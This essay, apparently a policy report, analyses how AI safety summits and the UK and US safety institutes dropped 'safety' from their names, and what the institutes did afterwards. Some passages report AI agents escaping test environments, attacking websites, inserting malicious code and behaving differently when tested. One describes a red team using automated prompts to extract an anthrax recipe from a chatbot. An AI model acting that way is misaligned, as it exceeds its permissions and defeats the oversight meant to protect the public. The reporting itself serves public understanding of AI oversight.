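Transformer wrote that the series had "strayed from its original purpose". It quoted Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that organises international discussions on AI governance, who worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". A year earlier, the newsletter had praised the British institute for dropping its work on bias to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and it judged the summit by the same standard. It slightly exaggerated the change by calling safety "the sole focus of the first two summits", since the Seoul agenda had also included innovation and inclusivity. Even so, it expected Delhi to be a little better than Paris.

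Politico was gloomier after the event. Its report, which the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg carried in translation, described a meeting that had grown from 150 delegates to 35,000 in under three years while discussion of safeguards moved to quiet corners. Amber Sinha of EDRi, a digital rights group, told Politico that safety had been in the background in Paris and was even further back in Delhi. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, agreed that trust and safety had become rather marginal. He also thought that one conversation had split into several.

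Other critics treated the summits' names as evidence. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* described a vision of safety that had "diluted over time", first to action and then to impact. The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* pointed out that all three summits since Bletchley had dropped "Safety", and suggested the meaning was obvious. Strictly, only Seoul dropped the word. The Indian outlet BOOM made the firmest claim about the name in *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*: "The word change isn't semantic. It's a policy position." It cited a Fortune report that Paris had already begun to shift from governance to commerce. Fortune's closing story, Nolan (2026), *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the declaration and a $200 billion boost in the same headline.

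A second group of reports treated "impact" as a new host's choice of subject. Abhijeet Kumar's *What makes India AI Impact Summit different from earlier global AI meetings*, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, explained it as a question of how people use AI, who benefits, and where emerging economies fit in. He wrote that Bletchley had paid little attention to these. Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans* said of India's framing that "instead of beginning with fear, it began with use", and added that model safety was not absent in Delhi. Amit Kumar (2026), in *Beyond 'Safety'*, contrasted "cautionary 'safety'" with "desirable 'impact'", and connected this contrast with the move from the Global North to the Global South.

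A columnist in Mint's *The significance of India's role in AI diffusion took centre stage* remembered fear as the dominant mood at Bletchley and found Delhi much more cheerful. He argued that the main challenge was now spreading intelligence rather than building it. He chaired one of the summit's expert groups, so he was not a neutral observer. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, from the American education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly welcomed a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

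National interest probably explains much of this. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reported in October that analysts thought wider adoption was a more immediate concern for India because its companies were not yet building the most advanced systems. A government in that position might choose the word "impact" without having a view on whether the warnings of catastrophe at Bletchley were right.

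The two groups of reports are partly compatible, since a host can change the subject for good reasons of its own and still leave less room for the old one. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described, without much blame, a shift from "AI safety" as the organising frame towards the spread and use of AI. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* likewise reported both Bletchley's focus on safety and the organisers' own reasons for changing the subject, although it called the earlier meetings "previous AI Impact Summits", a name none of them had.

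### What the four declarations contain

Each summit ended with a text that governments agreed on, so readers can check the claims about dilution against those texts. The table compares the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris statement as the Prime Minister of Canada published it, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

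The figures cover only the main text, not the title or the list of countries. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", while "security" excludes "secure" and "cybersecurity". The number in brackets is the rate per thousand words. The Bletchley text, for example, uses "safety" 12 times in about 1,135 words, a rate of 10.6.

| Text | Words (approx.) | "Safety" | "Safe" | "Risk" | "Security" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
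| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 12 (10.6) | 3 (2.6) | 18 (15.9) | 1 (0.9) |
| Seoul, 2024 | 682 | 8 (11.7) | 4 (5.9) | 4 (5.9) | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 4 (5.0) | 2 (2.5) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| Delhi, 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2.2) |

"Risk" becomes rarer with each summit. "Safety" was slightly more frequent at Seoul, the first summit without the word in its title, than at the summit before. That difference is too small to mean much, since one more "safety" in the short Seoul text would have raised the rate by 1.5, but it does show that a summit can drop the word from its title without using it less in its text. The rate of "safety" fell sharply at Paris, and the word does not appear in the Delhi text.

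The absence of "safety" and "risk" from the Delhi declaration is harder to explain. At the Paris rate, a text of its length would have contained "safety" four or five times. At the Bletchley rate, it would have contained "safety" about nine times and "risk" about 14 times. The decline is partly because the declaration covers seven themes instead of one, but the roughly 100 words on trust don't include "safety" either.

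The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration uses "Secure and Trusted AI" even in the section heading. The change came before the leaders met. A revised draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the new heading and contains neither "safety" nor "risk". The draft doesn't show who asked for the change. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed in Delhi, but any link to the change in wording is a guess.

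*AI Summitry*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, correctly stated that the declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety". It also quoted the text as if the governments had agreed that "potential security aspects remain important". The declaration says that "deepening our understanding" of those aspects remains important, which is a milder claim.

The counts are a weak guide to meaning. The single "security" in the Bletchley text is in the phrase "food security". The single "risk" in the Paris text concerns the reliability of information, while many of Bletchley's 18 concern the most advanced models, including risks from "unintended issues of control". Counting also misses harms described in other words. The Delhi text covers reskilling for workers and AI's demand for energy, two of the three problems that the Indian organisers had called urgent. It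 leaves out the third, bias, as well as Bletchley's concerns.

The counts are even weaker evidence about policy. None of the four texts is binding, and the Delhi governments stressed this especially, using "voluntary" ten times, or 11.2 times per thousand words, a higher rate than "safety" had at Bletchley. Fewer than 30 parties agreed the Bletchley text and 11 the Seoul one, whereas 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the Delhi declaration, and documents with more parties are usually blander.

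A government's signature is also weak evidence of its attitude to safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris text, which used "safe" or "safety" six times, and several headlines presented this as a rejection of safety. A year later both signed the Delhi text, which used neither word. Politico wrote that Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because the summit had moved so far from its safety aims. The British government never gave that reason, and if it was the real one, Britain's decision to sign in Delhi is hard to explain.

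### The network of institutes changes its name

Two months before the Delhi summit, the AI safety institutes' international network had also dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of 9 December 2025, confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members had met in San Diego the week before, and Britain became coordinator. In February 2025, Si Ying Thian had wondered what would happen to the network if two of its leading members stopped talking about safety, but all ten members remained after the name change.

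The government attributed the new name to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep pace with AI. It also argued that public trust would help people adopt the technology. The release uses "safety" only in the network's old name and never uses "risk". In November 2024 the founding members' mission statement, ISED Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), had described technical bodies that aimed "to advance AI safety", to help people understand the risks of advanced AI, and to suggest ways of reducing them.

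The little press coverage the change received seems to have come from trade and specialist outlets. MLex noted the loss of the word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) and Greenberg, writing for Digit, followed the government in describing the group as focused on measurement. There was no famous speaker to quote and no evident critic, and the new name is too long for most headlines.

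This renaming deserved more attention than it got. A single host chose each summit title, but ten members, including the EU and the United States, shared this name. It is also the most literal of the names, because the members test and measure AI models, and they still do. The UK institute reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* that the network had since met in Seoul to work on common testing practice.

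### Do the names form one trend?

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), two researchers from Lexsi Labs, argue that laws and official frameworks increasingly ask for evidence that an AI system has no hidden objectives and will not escape control, while testers can usually observe only how the system behaves. A model that conceals an objective during a test will produce the same record as a model that has none. Telling the two apart would require evidence from inside the model, and the researchers think that governments and some companies have been losing interest in looking for it.

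Under the heading "The Verification Retreat", they cite the names as signs of this. They list the British and American institutes and the summits, which went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". They accept that "each shift has an independent cause", but see a common move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release "as the dominant public frame".

Governments acting for separate reasons can still form a trend if similar pressures affect them all. Seth and Sankarapu suggest three such pressures: the wish to release products quickly, competition between countries, and the convenience of simple tests. Competition fits the summits well, since France was looking for investors and India wanted to sell AI services to the world. Seth and Sankarapu describe their claim as one about a trajectory, "not a proven longitudinal trend", and acknowledge that outside testing of models' behaviour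 has grown.

The Bletchley text contains evidence for their argument that they do not use. It refers to "future international AI Safety Summits", so the governments there expected the name to last. South Korea, France, India and Switzerland were all represented, and each later chose another name for its own summit. The network and the American consortium have also dropped "safety" from their names.

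One objection is that Seth and Sankarapu leave Seoul out of their sequence. With Seoul included, the summits went from "safety" to no theme, then to "action" and "impact". Only the first had "safety" in its title, so the word was dropped in 2024 and later summits did not bring it back. Another objection is that the Seoul Declaration already refers to the "AI Action Summit to be held in France", which means that the British and American governments had accepted the French name by May 2024, before either country changed its leaders or renamed its institute.

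The new names also reflected different changes in focus. The Delhi summit, like the one in Paris, widened the subject to jobs, energy and access and paid less attention to catastrophic risks, whereas the British institute had dropped bias and kept weapons and hacking. The International AI Safety Report still had "safety" in its title.

The trend in vocabulary is real, and the declarations are better evidence of it than the titles, because the use of "risk" in the declarations fell steadily from 15.9 per thousand words to none, while the titles changed erratically. The conclusion that this trend reflects a single policy of retreat is much weaker, since it requires the British change to point in the same direction as the French and Indian ones.

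Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). One of the summit's two priorities is "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", so Switzerland, like India, has kept safety in the programme without putting it in the title. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

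Switzerland chose the plain title before it announced the theme. Katharina Frey of the Swiss foreign ministry told the Indian site ThePrint that the name "truly aligns with our core values of neutrality" (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). The Seoul summit had also used only the name of its city, and few reporters read much into it at the time.

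## What the two institutes did after the change of name

Unlike a summit, an institute has staff, a budget and models to test, so what reporters wrote in 2025 can be checked against what happened. By November 2026 the British institute had spent 21 months under its new name, longer than under its old one, and the American centre had changed its name again.

In February 2025 reporters made four main claims about the British institute: it was dropping its work on bias, it was dropping its work on societal risks as a whole, it had lost interest in loss of control, and it was becoming a cybersecurity body. Only the claim about bias has proved largely accurate.

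### Bias and the other societal risks

In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said the AI Security Institute studied cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and "risks from autonomous systems". The institute's home page lists its tasks as evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and working on ways to reduce them. The New York Times, which reported from inside the institute in the spring of 2026, listed its main subjects as cyberthreats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour.

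Bias and discrimination appear in none of these lists. But the lists are short, and Baroness Lloyd introduced hers with the word "including", so the institute could have a small project on bias that it doesn't publicise.

Baroness Lloyd also partly answered a question that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked in 2025, about who would deal with the harms that the AI Security Institute no longer covered. She said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and that the rules already in force included equality legislation. On this view, equality law already applies to a bank whose lending software discriminates against some customers.

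That leaves a gap, because no regulator can examine the underlying model before its developer releases it. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (September 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the same gap for human rights in general. The committee said that regulators had no powers to test AI systems before release or to stop a release they thought unacceptable, and it wanted a new statutory oversight body.

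David Meyer's broader claim in Fortune, that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks", was wrong about manipulation. The institute ran large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the study in the journal Science. The New York Times reported that a 2025 institute study showed chatbots can swing people's political opinions. Adam Beaumont, then the institute's interim director, told the newspaper that the technology's mimicry of human behaviour was a major fear.

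A study that came out in 2025 may have started before the change of name, so its publication alone shows only that the institute finished the work. But the home page still featured the study in 2026, and the newspaper listed manipulation among the institute's current subjects.

The institute could keep studying manipulation more easily than bias. The 2023 plan had counted manipulation as misuse as well as a societal risk, but bias only as a societal risk. A body concerned with hostile states and criminals could therefore go on studying manipulation without contradicting its new name. The evidence on Meyer's claim is mixed, since the institute kept the societal risk that looks most like an attack and seems to have dropped bias. There is no sign that it did much work under either name on jobs, inequality or the environment, which Birtwistle also raised.

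### Loss of control

Meyer also inferred, from a press release that didn't mention the subject, that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI "running amok", but the later record contradicts this.

In August 2026 the institute announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during its evaluations. According to the Greek news site Reporter, these included attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code. Because no criminal or hostile state had asked for these actions, they are a safety problem by the engineers' test of intent. The institute was therefore still reporting on safety after "security" replaced it in the name.

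The subject was already in the news when the announcement came that summer. In early August, ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed that their agents had escaped test environments and hit outside organisations.

The institute's researchers also study whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Seth and Sankarapu thought governments were losing interest in this sort of problem. The institute's home page lists alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intended, among the solutions it is working on.

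Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said at the time of the renaming that the institute still took the subject seriously. Baroness Lloyd's list included autonomous systems eight months later, well before the incidents of summer 2026. Ministers may still have become more interested in the subject as models grew more capable.

### A cybersecurity body?

TechRadar and Infosecurity Magazine both suggested that the institute was turning to cybersecurity, and there is more evidence for this in 2026 than there was in 2025. Cyber tests have become the institute's best-known work. In the spring it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's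 newest chatbot. Beaumont came to the institute from GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that deals with communications and computer security.

The institute has also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have between a dangerous ability first appearing in a closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one, which nobody can recall. The testing of Chinese models also suggests that the institute acted on Kyle's instruction to test models from any country.

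The New York Times article opened with four members of the red team asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, which it refused to give. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The newspaper described the staff as a mix of "weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers", an unusual workforce for a cybersecurity agency.

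Even the institute's cyber work differs from what TechRadar's readers might have expected, because it mostly measures how well AI models can attack computers. The National Cyber Security Centre is still responsible for defending computers. Cyber work probably became more prominent because models became much better at hacking, which would have happened under either name.

The AI Now Institute made a different prediction in February 2025, that the British government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. This was partly right. The AI Security Institute works with Britain's national security agencies and shares much of its research only with certain government bodies and companies. Outsiders can't tell how much of that research deals with the armed forces' own use of AI, which was AI Now's main concern.

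### Staff and money in London

The British institute's growth suggests that the government did not want to do less about AI risk in general. The institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in spring 2026, and the institute claims on its home page to have more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Reporter, the government allocated £240 million to the institute in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million.

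These totals count heavily against the retreat reading, though they can't rule out a narrowing.

The institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. The institute gets no information about how companies train their most advanced models, so it can find out what a finished system does but little about why.

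### "More or less the same" in Washington

When the US institute became CAISI in June 2025, FedScoop judged its primary role to be "more or less the same". This prediction held for testing. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covered testing before and after release, as well as joint research. The old institute had agreements with fewer companies, and Microsoft and Google DeepMind are among the largest developers.

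The companies still volunteered their models, but the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements with them to match directives from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

CAISI's account of its own purpose had changed more than its activities. In a presentation in March 2026, NIST (2026) gave the centre five areas of focus:

- Supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy.
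- Shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI.
- Tracking competition between the United States and China.
- Supporting the secure deployment of American AI.
- Protecting American AI from adversaries.

The slide does not mention the centre's tests of whether models could help with biological weapons. It lists aims rather than activities, so the omission does not mean that the tests had stopped. But the first two aims are commercial, and a centre whose job includes encouraging people to adopt American AI has a reason to test it leniently. FedScoop had left the international and commercial duties out of its list in 2025, and by 2026 they came first.

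The centre also became involved in enforceable decisions. *Who is Chris Fall?*, a Financial Express profile of the centre's director, noted that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. Citing Politico, it reported that Fall was behind the discussions with Anthropic's executives about restoring access to two of the company's models. CAISI still had no power to forbid anything, but its director was negotiating for a department that had just done so. This role differed considerably from the collaborative research that NIST described in 2024.

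The biggest change was in publication. In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News said that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". Congress had started asking in August why the centre no longer released its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

To say the centre "stopped publishing" is a little too broad. NIST's news page lists guidance for companies from the centre, under its latest name, on preparing for and responding to incidents while training and evaluating AI. But the centre has stopped publishing the results of its tests on companies' models, at a time when the British institute was still publishing some of its own. Without those reports, nobody outside the government can tell whether the centre is testing less or only telling fewer people about it.

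### Axios's test

Days before the June 2025 announcement, Axios suggested judging the new centre by the resources the administration gave NIST. A year and a half later, the centre looks poorly funded. The New York Times reported that it would receive about $10 million in 2026 and compared this with the British institute's £360 million (about $480 million).

That comparison greatly exaggerates the gap, because £360 million is the government's total backing for the British institute and $10 million is the American centre's allocation for one year. The British annual budget is £66 million, or about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate. That is roughly nine times the American sum, whereas the newspaper's figures give a ratio of 48 to one. The Associated Press made the fairer comparison, putting the American sum at about one-eighth of the British annual budget.

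A nine-to-one difference in budget is still very large, especially as most of the companies whose models need testing are American. OpenAI asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre, which suggests that the companies did not see it as a threat. But the centre's low budget shows a retreat only if its earlier budget was higher. The press compared the centre's budget with that of its British counterpart, not with its own budget before the change of name, so Axios's test remains unfinished.

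The centre also lost a director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, within days of hiring him. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reported that Burns left after the White House discovered he used to work for Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months, without giving a public reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head.

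*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quoted an official who said everyone had understood from the outset that Fall's appointment was temporary. That doesn't quite match what the Commerce Department told MeriTalk when it appointed him, which was that he brought the scientific leadership needed to make sure America led the world in evaluating advanced models. In November, the centre still had no permanent director. The old institute, by contrast, had kept its first director for a year.

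On 12 October Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre about six months earlier. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information also reported that three of the centre's senior officials would now move to the White House and report to them. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally.

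Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Other people thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thought that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, to be decided in secret by the executive, and that this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Birtwistle had said something similar about Britain, but the American government had never made an announcement about bias that critics could object to.

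Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing was for if the administration was also encouraging the companies to hire outside evaluators. In September 2026 the administration had persuaded the leading companies to sign a voluntary pact to police themselves, but it had not said how it would monitor them.

### From AI to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Fox Business). The centre's name changed to CAISSI to match.

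The change from "AI" to "SI" was the clearest case of relabelling. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* pointed out that the order defined super intelligence as the same technologies that federal law already called artificial intelligence, though it gave officials 60 days to suggest a new definition. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still opens by describing it as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and research, with "SI" where Lutnick's 2025 statement had "AI".

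The change could cause confusion. TechRadar noted that AI researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. Anyone who knows the word in that sense might think the government had set up a centre to prepare for such a system, when it had only changed a term.

### Still "safety" in the headlines

In June 2025 several outlets reported the removal of "safety" from the American institute's name as the main news. When Fall resigned 13 months later, many headline writers put "safety" back in the name.

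*Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), published by the technology site The Next Web, described CAISI in its summary as "the renamed US AI Safety Institute", as did the first sentence of The News International's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns just 3 months after appoinment* (2026). The payments news site PYMNTS included "safety" in Chris Fall's job title in *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Collins (2026) did much the same for TechRadar in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, and Financial Express called Fall "Trump's AI safety head". The New York Times had already described CAISI as America's "own AI safety group".

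In November, the Associated Press used the phrase "the US center for AI safety" in a headline, which sounds like an official name. It reported that the centre had recently been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but not that it had once been the AI Safety Institute.

Reuters and MeriTalk used more exact descriptions. Reuters preferred "AI testing agency", and MeriTalk called CAISI the federal body responsible for evaluating advanced models. "Safety" is shorter, and it is more informative to a general reader than "standards and innovation" would be. Its use also suggests that reporters recognised the centre by its work and did not think that work had changed beyond recognition. But the term "safety agency" exaggerated CAISI's powers somewhat, since it suggests a body that can order a product off the market, which CAISI could not do.

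Bennet made a simpler mistake. He wrote that Fall had taken over "shortly after" the government restructured the AI Safety Institute, but the renaming had happened ten months earlier.

Reporters treated the British institute more consistently, generally using its new name and then describing its work in terms of safety testing. But they used the words "safety" and "security" loosely. For example, the New York Times called Australia's new body, which was influenced by both countries' experiences, an "AI security center", while ITPro called it an "AI Safety Institute".

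### Who may test American models first

The British institute's standing with American companies was at its highest in April 2026, when Anthropic gave it Mythos for safety testing. Anthropic had kept the model from general release because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in the world's computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos. In August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had anything similar.

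On 1 September Anthropic launched a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, and did not give it to the institute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that this pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that an American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners saw the models. If The Information was right,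 Cairncross, who heads that office, was already helping to run the American testing body when the office made the request.

The official also told Politico that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". But Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, had told a committee of MPs in writing that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the Americans had finished testing Astra first, or the policy was newer or less strict than the official suggested.

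On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The main facts have quite different levels of support:

| Claim | Who reported or confirmed it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, which said that only American organisations had the model; de Zoete, in his letter to MPs | Both parties said so publicly |
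| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for American tests | Politico, from a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior American official; a British official, to Bloomberg | Officials of both governments, none of them named |
| The White House withdrew the request | The Telegraph | Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters |

The account of Politico's sources comes from the Greek news site Enikos, which gave a full summary of Politico's story. Bloomberg's confirmation appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The report of a reversal depends on The Telegraph alone. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, and Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) both cite it, so they do not independently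 confirm the report.

Butcher also used the word "ban" for something that Politico had described as a request to wait. Letting the Americans test first is less drastic than a ban, but the difference may be small for the British institute, which can't test a model before release if the American tests take until release day. ITPro overstated a different point. Its subheading said that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but the article itself said "if confirmed" and did not show that Anthropic had refused the institute anything after Mythos 5.1.

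Reuters read the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. It did not report that Anthropic had since handed over Mythos 5.1. The British government had played down the affair, saying that the institute continued to work closely with the American government and both companies. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, who had spent the same week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in AI regulation and safety.

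The affair tests one argument for the British renaming. Transformer wrote in February 2025 that dropping bias as a subject would make the institute's work less likely to annoy Republicans, and many reporters assumed that the point was to please Washington. Whatever goodwill the new name earned, it did not guarantee access. "Security" may even be the worse word for this purpose. A government that sees advanced models mainly as a matter of national security has a reason to keep them from foreigners, including allies, until it has protected itself, and the White House gave that reason.

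### Goodwill and the law

Taylor (2026) asked in late October whether the institute was "still fit for purpose" as calls for regulation grew, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for The House, a magazine about Parliament. Taylor credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as those countries developed more powerful AI agents, but said it was treading "a delicate path".

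In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) called the British institute "highly effective". They credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting skilled people into government for less than companies would pay them. But they wrote that its way of working had been "under threat", because it relies on early access to models and cannot compel anybody to provide it.

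The government set up the institute without legal powers in 2023, so the change of name did not cause this weakness. But Kyle had said in early 2025 that he meant to make the companies' voluntary agreements compulsory. In August 2026 Narayan said only that the government would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help.

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarised ten weaknesses that the MPs wanted ministers to fix, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models for testing.

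The MPs proposed a law with both "safety" and "security" in its title. A separate body would have the power to pause dangerous training, delay a release or suspend a service. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence but would not become a regulator.

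## Headlines and sources compared

Some headlines about the two institutes made the change look bigger than their articles did. A rough count of how often this happened covered 26 news reports, 17 on the British renaming and nine on the American one.

Most of the headlines fall into two groups by verb. The first group describes a removal, with verbs such as "drops", "removes" and "ditches". It includes MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Creative Collaboration's *Trump admin takes ‘safety’ out of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2025), and a TechCrunch report reposted by Kowatek as *UK drops ‘safety’ from its AI body, now called AI Security Institute*. The second group describes a renaming, with neutral verbs such as "renames" and "becomes". It includes McKay's *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks* and Raywood's *AI Safety Institute Takes New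 Name to Include Security*. A few headlines fit neither group, including UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) and *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* from ASME, an American engineering society.

An article counts as retreat if it suggests the government is turning away from AI safety in general or putting growth ahead of it. It counts as narrowing if the reporter or someone quoted says the institute will leave some risks aside and work on others. It counts as relabelling if it reports no subject being dropped or says the work is much the same.

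The last column compares each article with what a reader would expect from its headline alone. A headline suggests retreat if it says "safety" was dropped entirely or ranked below something else, narrowing if it says a named subject was dropped or the focus changed, and relabelling if it reports only a new name.

| Source | Headline | Verb | Article | Headline against article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
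| McKeon | "Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech" | Removal | Narrowing | Same |
| The Independent | "Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI" | Removal | Narrowing | Same |
| Meyer | "U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic" | Removal | Narrowing | Stronger |
| Kowatek | "UK drops 'safety' from its AI body" | Removal | Retreat | Same |
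| Computing | "UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'" | Removal | Retreat | Same |
| Jennings-Trace | "UK renames AI Security Institute, drops 'safety' in pivot to cybersecurity" | Removal | Narrowing | Stronger |
| Coulter | "UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand" | Removal | Relabelling | Stronger |
| Robertson | "US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute" | Removal | Narrowing | Stronger |
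| NBC News | "Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute" | Removal | Relabelling | Stronger |
| MeriTalk | "Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand" | Removal | Relabelling | Stronger |
| Creative Collaboration | "Trump admin takes 'safety' out of U.S. AI Safety Institute" | Removal | Relabelling | Stronger |
| Computer Weekly | "Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic" | Renaming | Narrowing | Weaker |
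| Infosecurity Magazine | "UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift" | Renaming | Narrowing | Weaker |
| Jackson | "UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety" | Renaming | Retreat | Same |
| Silicon Republic | "UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus" | Renaming | Narrowing | Same |
| Raywood | "AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security" | Renaming | Relabelling | Same |
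| McKay | "UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks" | Renaming | Narrowing | Same |
| Say | "AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute" | Renaming | Narrowing | Weaker |
| FedScoop | "Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute" | Renaming | Relabelling | Same |
| Broadband Breakfast | "AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation" | Renaming | Narrowing | Weaker |
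| Nextgov | "Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute" | Renaming | Relabelling | Same |
| MLex | "New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role" | Renaming | Relabelling | Same |
| UKTN | "AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards" | Other | Narrowing | Same |
| The Stack | "UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance" | Other | Retreat | Same |
| Thian | "UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute" | Other | Narrowing | Same |
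| ASME | "Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security" | Other | Relabelling | Same |

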